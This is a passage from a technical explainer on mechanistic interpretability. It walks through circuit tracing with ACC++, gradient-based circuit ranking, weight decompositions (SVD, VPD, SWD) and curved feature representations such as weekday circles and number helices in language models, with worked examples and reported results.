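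The threshold is k/m, with k between 1.5 and 2.5, so the attention has to fall to about twice an equal share. A lower k gives a larger circuit. Franco and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic, and they chose this range for k because attention weights in their models were mostly near or below an equal share, with a long tail of much larger values.

Greedy removal doesn't guarantee the smallest set. ACC++ estimates the candidates' effects only once, although every removal changes the softmax and thus the effects of the remaining candidates. It also stops as soon as the attention is below the threshold, so it can leave out signals that would have supported the same attention on their own. Because it evaluates the parts separately, it can also select a signal that another part mostly cancels. If one MLP layer adds 10 to a score along some direction and a later one subtracts 9, the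 first layer's signal can rank near the top even though the direction adds only 1 in total.

### One connection in the IOI circuit

A connection between two heads of GPT-2 small illustrates the procedure. The prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and the correct answer is "Kelly". Head 9.9, a name mover, attends from the final "to" to "Kelly", and the purpose of the trace is to find out why.

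At the final "to", one of the 118 earlier vectors is the output of head 8.6, an inhibition head. ACC++ projects this output onto the left singular vectors of head 9.9, which shows that it contributes to the attention on "Kelly". For a prompt of 15 tokens and k = 2.5, the attention threshold is about 0.17. ACC++ removes signals to bring the attention below this threshold. Head 8.6 is one of their sources, so the trace gets an edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9.

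On the source side, four heads write a matching signal into "Kelly". Franco and colleagues label the signal on both sides "second item in a parallel pair". Kelly is the second person in the sentence, so the match directs head 9.9 to her name. The trace then continues with head 8.6, which attended from the final "to" to the second "Jack".

A language model generated the label from texts in which the signal was strong. Most of the ten examples that Franco and colleagues print are code or formulas, where the marked token is, for instance, a y after an x or a 2 after a 1. This suggests the signal is not specific to names.

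### How the traces compare with other circuits

ACC++ gives much smaller circuits than ACC. The table lists the average number of nodes and edges per prompt for IOI, the pronoun task and Greater-Than. A head can count as several nodes if it attends between several pairs of tokens.

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
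| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Pronouns | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronouns | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

Most ACC++ signals use only one singular vector. Part of the reduction from ACC comes from the new stopping rule: ACC had to account for all of the relative attention, while ACC++ only has to push the attention below a threshold. Some of what the smaller circuits leave out may therefore still be relevant.

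Franco and colleagues also compared the traces with the first published circuit for each task. They measured precision, the share of the trace that belongs to the published circuit, and recall, the share of the published circuit that the trace contains. ACC++ overlapped with the published circuits about as much as ACC and several patching-based methods did. The agreement is reassuring because ACC++ uses no patching, but it doesn't show which method is right where the methods differ. A published circuit describes a whole task, so a correct trace of one prompt may leave out parts that matter only on other prompts.

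Interventions provide more direct evidence. Removing or strengthening ACC++ signals substantially changed how well the models did IOI, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. The interventions changed the residual stream only slightly (cosine similarity of about 0.99 before and after), so they are less likely to have broken the model by giving it unusual activations.

Tracing a prompt takes 5 to 10 seconds on CPUs for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma-2 2B.

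### How many signals have a clear meaning?

Franco and colleagues tried to label the signals from 100 IOI prompts automatically. For each signal, they searched a large collection of texts for pairs of tokens in which one token has a large component along the signal's direction and the other has a large component along its partner direction (vₖ if the signal lies along uₖ). One language model wrote a short description of the 40 strongest examples. A second model judged whether the description fitted 20 of these examples and 20 random ones.

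A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones. The table compares the models by median accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Signals | Interpretable | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
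| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

For comparison, the median accuracy for sparse autoencoder features was 0.76 in earlier work, and guessing would give 0.50. Many descriptions seem to be too broad. At the median precision and recall for Gemma, the judge would accept 16 of the 20 strong examples but also about 12 of the 20 random ones.

The test is also lenient because the 20 strong examples come from the same 40 that the first model used to write the description. The test doesn't measure whether the description predicts when the signal will be strong in new texts. Franco and colleagues call the labels suggestive and recommend checking them by hand.

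The share of interpretable signals was lowest in Gemma-2 2B, which is by far the largest of the three models but small by current standards. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than size. But the result gives little reason to expect most signals in much larger models to be interpretable.

### Prompt wording and language

Because ACC++ traces each prompt separately, it can show differences between prompts that averaging over a task would hide. Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates and two name orders, and traced the prompts that each model answered correctly. They treated a circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with its singular vector, and measured how much two circuits differ.

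In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups according to name order. In one, which includes the prompt with Jack and Kelly, the repeated name comes first. In the other, it comes second, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The answer to this prompt, "Justin", is not the second item in a pair, and the trace contains more general signals about parallel structure instead.

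Head 9.9 moves the answer to the output in both groups, but its combined destination signals for the two groups had a negative cosine similarity. This fits the inhibition channel that Merullo and colleagues found, where the sign of the signal determined which name head 9.9 avoided. Comparing only the heads in each circuit would not reveal this difference, because head 9.9 appears in both.

Pythia-160M's circuits varied more with the wording of the template than with the order of the names. One template contained "to" twice because it included the phrase "commuting to the station". In the circuit for that template, head 4.5 also attended from the second "to" to itself, and its signal marked the word as coming before a noun phrase. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not divide clearly by either name order or template, which suggests that finer details of the prompt affected them.

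Franco and colleagues then translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for all four languages contained mostly the same heads and MLP layers, but the signals were partly specific to each language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

Circuits also differed more between more distantly related languages. The difference had a correlation of 0.83 with a measure of syntactic distance and 0.88 with distance in the language family tree. But four languages form only six pairs, and three of those pair English with a Romance language, so the contrast between English and the others could produce most of the correlation.

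### Where the traces stop

ACC++ can show that an MLP layer made a head attend to a token, but not what made the MLP layer write the signal that did this. In Gemma-2 2B's trace for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, MLP layer 17 writes a signal into "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas".

The gap is larger when MLP layers supply most of the answer directly. Franco and colleagues traced a prompt containing the sentence "Mary gave me a book and a card" and its French translation, cut off after "une" ("a"). Gemma-2 2B completes it with "carte". Two heads that attend from "une" to the English word "card" together account for 19 per cent of the traced contributions to the logit of "carte", and four MLP layers together account for 67 per cent. Removing the English sentence lowers the probability of "carte" from 0.99 to about 0.08, so the English text matters,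 but the trace can't show whether it also affects the answer through these MLP layers.

ACC++ also explains only where a head attends, because its edges come from the QK matrix. If an earlier head changes what a later head copies but not where the later head attends, the trace contains no edge between them. In the IOI circuit, duplicate-token heads affect inhibition heads partly by changing what the inhibition heads copy.

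### Gradients from paraphrased prompts

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies SVD to gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's performance. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, ranks the parts of a model by how much they contribute to a task. Each attention head counts as one part, represented by its value and output matrices, and each MLP layer counts as two, W_in and W_out. GPT-2 small therefore has 168 parts, made up of 144 heads and 24 MLP matrices. The ranking does not use the query and key matrices.

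Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each task and five paraphrases of each prompt. They averaged the gradients over the paraphrases to partly cancel the effects of wording while keeping those of the task.

For the heads of each layer, they put the 100 average gradients into a matrix and took its SVD. They did the same for the MLP matrices of each layer. They kept the first components that together account for 95 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm, and gave each part the score

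coherence × share

The coherence is the length of the average gradient after scaling each of the 100 gradients to length 1, so it is 1 if they all point the same way. It is the same for all parts in one of these matrices. The share is the squared length of a part's entries in the singular vectors kept, divided by the number of weights in that part. The singular values determine only which components are kept, and all kept components count equally.

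This score depends partly on how a head's scale is split between its value and output weights, which is arbitrary. Doubling the value weights and halving the output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it halves the gradient for the value weights and doubles the gradient for the output weights, so the head's score can change.

Zhang and colleagues compared their ranking with three versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching. To test a ranking, they patched its top heads between prompts with different answers and measured how quickly the effect approached that of patching all heads. Their method was about as good as all three versions on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and better for the first ten heads on four of those tasks.

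On IOI, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the published circuit of 26 heads, whereas a random choice of ten would include about two. One version of edge attribution patching did equally well. Rankings based only on the length of the gradients, or only on how well their directions agree, did worse on all six tasks, so the SVD captures something that these simpler summaries of the same gradients miss.

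The new method finds a circuit without a second set of prompts, although its evaluation uses one. It needs a measure of success, such as the difference in logits between a correct and an incorrect answer, and 500 gradients per task. It produces a ranking for the whole task rather than a map of the connections on one prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 12 tasks. Nine parts from layers 0 to 2 helped with all of them, while parts that served one task or a few related tasks were mostly in layers 7 to 11. The parts specific to two versions of Greater-Than were mainly heads 9.1 and 10.7. Restricting the residual stream to the directions associated with these parts increased the correct answer's logit lead by 0.32 and 0.40 on those two tasks. According to the paper's text, this had no significant effect on the other ten tasks, but its table marks several significant reductions, including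 one of 0.50 on IOI.

The text also lists seven heads specific to IOI, while the table counts only six. Six of the seven, including heads 8.6 and 9.9, belong to the published circuit. The seventh, head 8.3, also stood out in the weight-based search by Merullo and colleagues, although deleting its top-scoring component hardly affected head 9.9. Head 8.3 could still contribute to IOI through another path, because the gradients measure the effect on the model's answer.

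## What happens when a head uses more directions than it has dimensions?

The QK matrix of a GPT-2 head has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors with nonzero singular values. The left vectors are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the right vectors. A model in superposition stores features in overlapping directions, and the architecture allows a head to respond to more than 64 of them. In Franco and colleagues' main experiments, the singular vectors aligned with the features, but each head had at least as many dimensions as feature pairs. That alignment can't continue unchanged when a head has more feature pairs than dimensions.

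### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a head's OV matrix copies three features that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If it copies all three equally strongly, the matrix is

W = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ

which has the rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both singular values are 1.5, so any two perpendicular directions are valid singular vectors. At most one of the three features can coincide with a singular vector, and even that would be chance.

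Another method that used only W would not do better, because two perpendicular features copied at strength 1.5 give exactly the same matrix as five features 72 degrees apart copied at strength 0.6.

If the features have unequal strengths, the singular vectors are unique but can be misleading. If the head copies the three features at strengths 3, 2 and 1, the singular values are 3.87 and 2.13. The first singular vector is 15 degrees from f₁, the strongest feature. The second is 15 degrees from the line through f₃, the weakest, while f₂ is 45 degrees from both. A researcher who matched each singular vector to its nearest feature would miss f₂, the second-strongest.

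### A toy head with too many feature pairs

Franco and colleagues tested this case in their toy model. They gave a head five dimensions and 5 to 10 feature pairs to attend to, with target scores that fell in equal steps from one pair to the next. They also trained heads with ten dimensions and 10 to 20 pairs.

The pairs with the highest target scores each kept their own pair of singular vectors, while those with the lowest scores shared the component with the smallest singular value. Franco and colleagues found this surprising. By the Eckart–Young theorem, if the features were orthonormal, the closest rank-five matrix to the ideal one would instead represent only the five strongest pairs.

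They conclude that most singular vectors still correspond to a single feature. Even so, most features may share a singular vector with others. If ten pairs have to fit into five components and only the last component is shared, four pairs each have their own component and the other six share the last one.

Sharing causes errors in attention. Suppose a component's singular vectors point along f₁ + f₂ and g₁ + g₂. The product

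(f₁ + f₂)(g₁ + g₂)ᵀ

contains the intended terms f₁g₁ᵀ and f₂g₂ᵀ, but also f₁g₂ᵀ and f₂g₁ᵀ. A head that should link opening brackets to closing brackets and question words to question marks would therefore also link opening brackets to question marks. When such a component contributes to a score, a researcher can't tell from the contribution which of the features was present.

In some Pythia-160M heads, components with small singular values dominate attention. These components may be mixtures of several features, if trained heads share components as the toy head does. This is a conjecture, because the experiment was preliminary and covered only small artificial heads.

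A real model can also divide the work among several heads. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions in total. Franco and colleagues leave open how features are distributed across heads, and point to an earlier toy model in which several heads jointly compute one output. Taking the SVD of each head separately would split such a computation into pieces.

### Removing the orthogonality constraint

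A matrix can also be a sum of rank-one parts that overlap, with more parts than it has rows or columns. Since many such sums give the same matrix, a method needs some other criterion to choose among them. Researchers at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and elsewhere propose one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes every weight matrix as

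W = p₁r₁ᵀ + p₂r₂ᵀ + … + p_C r_Cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent pₖrₖᵀ reads along rₖ and writes along pₖ. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact.

VPD looks for subcomponents that the model needs only a few of at a time. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask, which can take any value from g to 1, and checks whether the model's predictions stay the same. It can therefore remove all or part of a subcomponent with g = 0, but always leaves one with g = 1 intact.

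Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in predictions (KL divergence) when the masks are random
- the change in predictions when gradient ascent picks the masks that do the most damage
- a penalty on the importance values
- a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important, which grows slightly faster than the frequency itself
- the squared size of Δ

The masks vary independently because removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together is too weak a test. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD counts both as important.

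The three features at 120 degrees show how these terms can favor one decomposition over another. Suppose each token contains one of the three, equally often, and later layers use only which feature the head's output is closest to. With the singular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each token needs one component. Tokens with f₁ need the first, and tokens with f₂ or f₃ need the second, whose sign distinguishes them. Splitting W into f₁f₁ᵀ, f₂f₂ᵀ and f₃f₃ᵀ also requires one part per token, so the frequency penalty determines which decomposition is preferred. The two SVD components are important for 1/3 and 2/3 of tokens, while the three overlapping parts are important for 1/3 each. The overlapping parts have a lower total penalty because the penalty grows faster than the frequency.

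If later layers depend on the head's exact output, all three parts are important for every token. A token with f₁ should give 1.5f₁, but f₁f₁ᵀ alone gives only f₁. In that case, the SVD is the simpler description. Whether a head uses two directions or three therefore depends on its inputs and on what the rest of the model does with its output.

### VPD in a 67-million-parameter model

The researchers trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these had a mean importance above one in a million, and each token used an average of 205.

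VPD could have used more subcomponents than an SVD has components, but overall it did not. Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so an SVD of all 24 would have up to 18,432 components. In the attention part of layer 1, VPD used 15 subcomponents for the query matrix, 48 for the key matrix, 226 for the value matrix and 97 for the output matrix. Each of the six heads in that layer has 128 dimensions. If the 15 query subcomponents are sufficient, no head there reads more than 15 directions from the destination token, so the 128-dimension limit has no effect on its queries. But this layer has the fewest active subcomponents in a small model, so heads in larger models may still reach the limit.

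VPD is more useful here because it separates directions that SVD would combine. Every query subcomponent can interact with every key subcomponent, whereas SVD pairs each query direction with a single key direction. One query subcomponent in layer 1 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". If the head used only these three subcomponents and weighted the two key subcomponents equally, SVD would merge the two key directions into one singular vector.

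The subcomponents can also span several heads. One query and one key subcomponent, both important on more than 96 per cent of tokens, together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect.

The arbitrary split between query and key weights also affects VPD less than it affects an SVD of W_Q alone. Changing the split alters the vectors pₖ but not the read directions rₖ, and it changes the training objective only through the penalty on Δ.

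When most subcomponents are removed, the decomposition only approximates the original model. The last column of the table shows what share of its training compute the original model had used when its loss was as high as the decomposition's.

| Subcomponents in use | Next-token loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
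| Importance values as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Adversarial masks do much more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still destroy the model's predictions. The researchers say complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

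Very small circuits can also look complete but fail under adversarial masks. For "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six subcomponents alone raise this to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose how much of each remaining subcomponent to restore. A circuit pruned to withstand such masks had 150 subcomponents, and the probability still fell to 0.443.

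*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* mainly compares VPD with transcoders, networks that learn to imitate MLP layers using sparse features. With each method's usual training objective, VPD had a lower loss for the same number of active parts. VPD no longer had a consistent advantage when the objectives were matched, although its results depended less on the evaluation objective.

### Sparse weight decomposition

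A cheaper alternative comes from Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) approximates a matrix W by a product AB in which many entries of A and B are zero. For recorded inputs h, written as rows, it minimises

average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K non-zero entries in A and B together

Column i of A and row i of B form one unit, which reads from some input coordinates and writes to some output coordinates. Finding the best solution is intractable, so the algorithm alternates between fitting A and fitting B, keeping a fixed number of entries in each. Without recorded inputs, it minimises the Frobenius norm of W − AB instead.

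Unlike singular vectors, SWD's units don't have to be perpendicular, so they can overlap. But the standard version still has only as many units as the smaller dimension of W, which is 768 in GPT-2 small.

Yan and colleagues replaced the W_out matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 small with one limited to half as many non-zero entries. With 16,384 tokens of text, the replacement raised the next-token loss by only 0.0009. Transcoders needed about two million tokens to do as well.

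They also compared SWD with SVD on IOI, Greater-Than, pronouns and a task based on code documentation. For each task, they ranked the units by estimated effect and counted the non-zero weights, or edges, in the smallest set of units that preserved a given share of performance. SVD and a decomposition based on random perpendicular directions both needed more edges than SWD, so SWD's lower count comes from its sparse entries rather than from splitting the matrix into units.

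However, the edge count favours SWD by design. A singular component of W_out has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 edges, because singular vectors rarely contain zeros. An SWD unit averages 1,536 at the sparsity above, so SWD would need fewer edges even if it needed twice as many units. Having fewer edges makes a circuit easier to draw, but doesn't show that its units match the model's features better.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. The input coordinates of W_out are neurons, which are distinct parts of the model, but its output coordinates are those of the residual stream, which are arbitrary. Rotating the stream would leave the singular values unchanged but would generally make SWD's sparse write vectors dense.

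SWD also needed fewer edges than a version of VPD. Yan and colleagues could not use the original because its replacement of this matrix did not reach the required accuracy, even after 1.6 billion tokens. They trained their substitute to reproduce the matrix's output with the importance values as masks, and its stated objective has no adversarial masks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the parts that VPD's stricter test would select.

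Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small was harder because the errors accumulated. The loss was 3.90, and retraining the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44. The whole procedure used about 21 million tokens, while a model trained from scratch with equally sparse weights had a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. After retraining, however, the replacement's units are no longer derived from the original weights alone.

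### Choosing between the methods

| | SVD | VPD | SWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts per matrix | at most the rank | chosen by the researcher | the smaller dimension |
| Can parts overlap? | no | yes | yes |
| Text needed | none | training data | none, or a few thousand tokens |
| Reproduces the matrix | exactly | exactly if Δ is included | approximately |
| Fixed by the matrix | almost entirely | no | no |

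SVD's main practical advantage is that two researchers who decompose the same matrix get the same components, although signs may differ, and so may components whose singular values are nearly equal. They can therefore check a claim about a particular component without repeating a training run.

VPD and SWD can separate overlapping directions, but their results depend on further choices. Yan and colleagues warn that SWD's units can change with the objective, the recorded text, the starting point and the number of non-zero entries. The Goodfire researchers are not confident that VPD's loss terms are the best way to define simple parts.

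Some evidence suggests that VPD's results don't depend entirely on these choices. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders used more features when more were available. But a stable number doesn't guarantee that each run finds the same subcomponents.

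## What does the method miss when a feature lies on a curve?

Language models often arrange the values of an ordered feature, such as the day of the week, the size of a number or the length of a line of text, along a curve instead of giving each value its own direction. Interpretability researchers call this curve a manifold. It usually lies in a subspace of a few dimensions. SVD can find this subspace, but the singular values and vectors don't describe the curve's shape within it.

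### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the days of the week at equal angles on a circle of radius 1. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, the vector for day j is

xⱼ = (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

The seven vectors have a mean of zero. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of ½, so the covariance matrix is half the identity. A matrix with these vectors as its rows has two equal singular values, √3.5 ≈ 1.87.

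PCA finds the plane that contains the circle, but any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally valid principal components because their singular values are equal. The components and their variances also don't show the order of the days, since swapping Tuesday and Thursday on the circle would leave them unchanged. The order appears only when a researcher plots the seven labelled points in the plane.

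The covariance doesn't reveal that the points lie on a circle, because two independent yes-or-no features, each with a value of 0.71 or −0.71, have the same covariance matrix. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such cases with a test that uses the points themselves. Part of the test searches for the rotation of the plane at which the two coordinates share the least information. For the yes-or-no features, this minimum is zero. On a circle, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so no rotation makes them independent.

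### A head that rotates the circle

Suppose a head's OV matrix shifts each day forward by a fixed number of days. It acts in the plane of the circle as a rotation R by an angle θ, with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Because RᵀR is the identity, both singular values are 1 for any θ.

Comparing the left and right singular vectors gives the angle θ. Any unit vector in the plane can serve as vₖ, and uₖ is then vₖ rotated by θ, so uₖ · vₖ = cos θ. The angle also determines the eigenvalues, which are cos θ ± i sin θ.

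| Shift | Angle | Singular values | uₖ · vₖ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 51.4° | 1 and 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 ± 0.78i |
| 3 days | 154.3° | 1 and 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 ± 0.43i |
| 6 days | 308.6° | 1 and 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 ± 0.78i |

Shifting six days forward is the same as shifting one day back, but the matrix for this shift has the same eigenvalues as the matrix for one day forward. So the eigenvalues give the size of the rotation but not its direction. To find the direction, a researcher has to apply the matrix to Monday's vector and check whether the result is Tuesday's or Sunday's.

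Single components are misleading here. In the three-day head, uₖ and vₖ point in nearly opposite directions, so each component on its own seems to cancel a direction, although the head only moves days around the circle. Keeping just one component flattens the circle into a line. If v₁ = (1, 0), the output is then the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday.

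A QK matrix can use the same rotation to compare two days. If the destination token's day is at angle α and the source token's day at angle β, the score is

xᵀRy = cos(α − β − θ)

The head then attends most to the day that lies θ behind the destination's day. With u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), the two components contribute cos α cos(β + θ) and sin α sin(β + θ). For the best-matching source day, these equal cos²α and sin²α, which are 1 and 0 if the destination day is Monday, but 0.05 and 0.95 if it is Wednesday. Tracing the Monday prompt would therefore point to component 1 and tracing the Wednesday prompt to component 2, although the head makes the same comparison in both.

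### Small components and fine distinctions

A circle needs two dimensions, but a curve with finer bends needs more, and the fine bends usually have the least variance. Suppose a model stores each number n from 0 to 99 as the vector

(10 cos(2πn/100), 10 sin(2πn/100), 3 cos(2πn/10), 3 sin(2πn/10), cos(πn))

As the number increases from 0 to 99, the first two coordinates go once around a large circle and the next two go ten times around a smaller one. The last coordinate is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 50, 50, 4.5, 4.5 and 1, so PCA ranks the large circle first, the smaller circle second and parity last.

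The table shows what remains after dropping the smallest components. For the last column, we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate and guess which of two neighbouring numbers produced the result.

| Components kept | Variance kept | Distance between neighbours | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.9% | 0.63 | 27% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.80 | 0.3% |

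The last component holds 0.9 per cent of the variance but supplies half of the squared distance between neighbours. Dropping it hardly changes the distance between numbers that are far apart. For example, 10 and 60 are 20 units apart with or without the last three components. On a circle with radius A and period T, the step from n to n + 1 has length 2A sin(π/T), so a small circle can still separate neighbours well if its period is short.

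Numbers in real models have a similar structure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the vector for a number in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B as a generalised helix, which combines one straight direction with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, the first principal component for the numbers 0 to 99 varied roughly linearly with the number, and circles with longer periods were generally larger. The circles that best separate neighbouring numbers have short periods, so they tend to be small.

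In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give causal evidence that a fine term matters. They found two neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that write the period-2 term, which separates odd results from even ones. When they set both neurons to zero on questions such as "Which month comes six months after August?", probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

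An attention head can apply large weights to a small circle in activation space, so truncating the SVD of recorded activations and truncating the SVD of the head's QK matrix can remove different parts of the same curve.

### Heads that compare two curves

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) describes attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that align two curves much as the QK matrix above aligns two days. The study used text with a fixed line width, where the model has to predict line breaks. It does this by comparing the number of characters since the last break with the width of earlier lines.

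The researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and their first six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance. A linear probe, meaning a linear function trained to predict the count from activations, still achieved an R² of 0.985, so a very good linear fit doesn't rule out a curve.

The comparison needs at least two dimensions. If the model stored the count i and the line width k as positions along one direction each, a head's score would be proportional to i × k, so it would grow with either number instead of peaking when the two are close. With two or more dimensions, a head can rotate one curve relative to the other so that the score peaks at a chosen difference.

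Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a rotation by training one set of probes for the count and another for the line width. In the residual stream, the cosine between probes from the two sets was at most about 0.25. After they applied a boundary head's query weights to one set and its key weights to the other, the cosine rose to almost 1 for pairs in which the count was slightly below the line width. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such structure. This comparison reveals the offset, which can't be determined from the singular values of a rotation, but it requires knowing in advance which variable to look for.

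PCA of one head's output would miss a curve that forms only when the model adds several heads' outputs. The model combines several boundary heads with different offsets because no single head can distinguish every distance. One of them responds almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Each boundary head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum forms a curve in two dimensions. The first-layer heads that count characters also each write along a nearly straight line, and only their sum is curved.

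Interventions confirmed that the model uses the count. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the average vector for the true count with the average for another count. Making this swap only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting the subspace increased the loss mainly where the next token was a line break.

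Some research on attention heads uses the word "manifold" for something flat. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) compare a head's average outputs in correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. They take the SVD of the differences, keep the first few singular vectors, and correct the head when its output extends too far into the subspace those vectors span. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 47.8 to 53.0 per cent. The result supports using a flat subspace, but it is not evidence of a curve.

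### Do models calculate with the weekday circle?

Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by clustering the directions of sparse autoencoders. The circles usually lay in the second and third principal components of a cluster. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so a researcher who looked only at that component would have missed the order of the days.

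A model can have a weekday circle without being able to use it for arithmetic. On 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B gave 31 correct answers and Llama 3 8B gave 29. GPT-2 has a weekday circle too, but it gave only 8 correct answers, about as many as guessing would give.

To test whether the larger models used the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle within the first five principal components at the weekday token. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

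Intervening on the circle was usually more effective than swapping only the first five principal components. But this comparison favours the circle, because the swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, and that part could still contain information about the original day. A point on a fitted circle also did nearly as well as the whole activation, which is stronger evidence.

The model could read the day from the circle and then do the arithmetic in another way. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating the circle. When they patched the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from month questions into addition prompts produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases,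 and never produced the name of a month.

Information about the answer appears at the last token after layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. Someone who saw only the circle for the starting month and the later circle for the answer might wrongly conclude that the model rotates one into the other.

The space between the days may not represent anything either. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's vector towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times shifted the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar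 size.

They then tested whether these shifts affect the time the model predicts, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's vector halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the part of the late–early difference outside the circle changed the prediction by −1.8 hours in the "early" direction and +1.1 hours in the "late" direction. Clock time was mainly in the first principal component, almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle.

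Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's later activations changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states. Stating uncertainty between two days moved the vector towards the centre, close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, rather than into the gap between them.

The smooth curve between the seven average vectors is therefore the researchers' interpolation, and a good fit through seven points can't show that the model uses the points in between. This result may not apply to other curves, because the days of the week are separate values. Gupta and colleagues also caution that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive to changes than others.

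### Waves that PCA produces

PCA can also show waves where nothing in the model oscillates. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) discusses these "phantom oscillations", which Shinn described in 2023. They can result from noise, data that vary smoothly over time or space, or small shifts between observations.

Suppose a model represents the numbers 1 to 100 with 99 yes-or-no features in perpendicular directions: "greater than 1", "greater than 2" and so on. None of them is periodic. Yet the value of principal component k for the number n is proportional to

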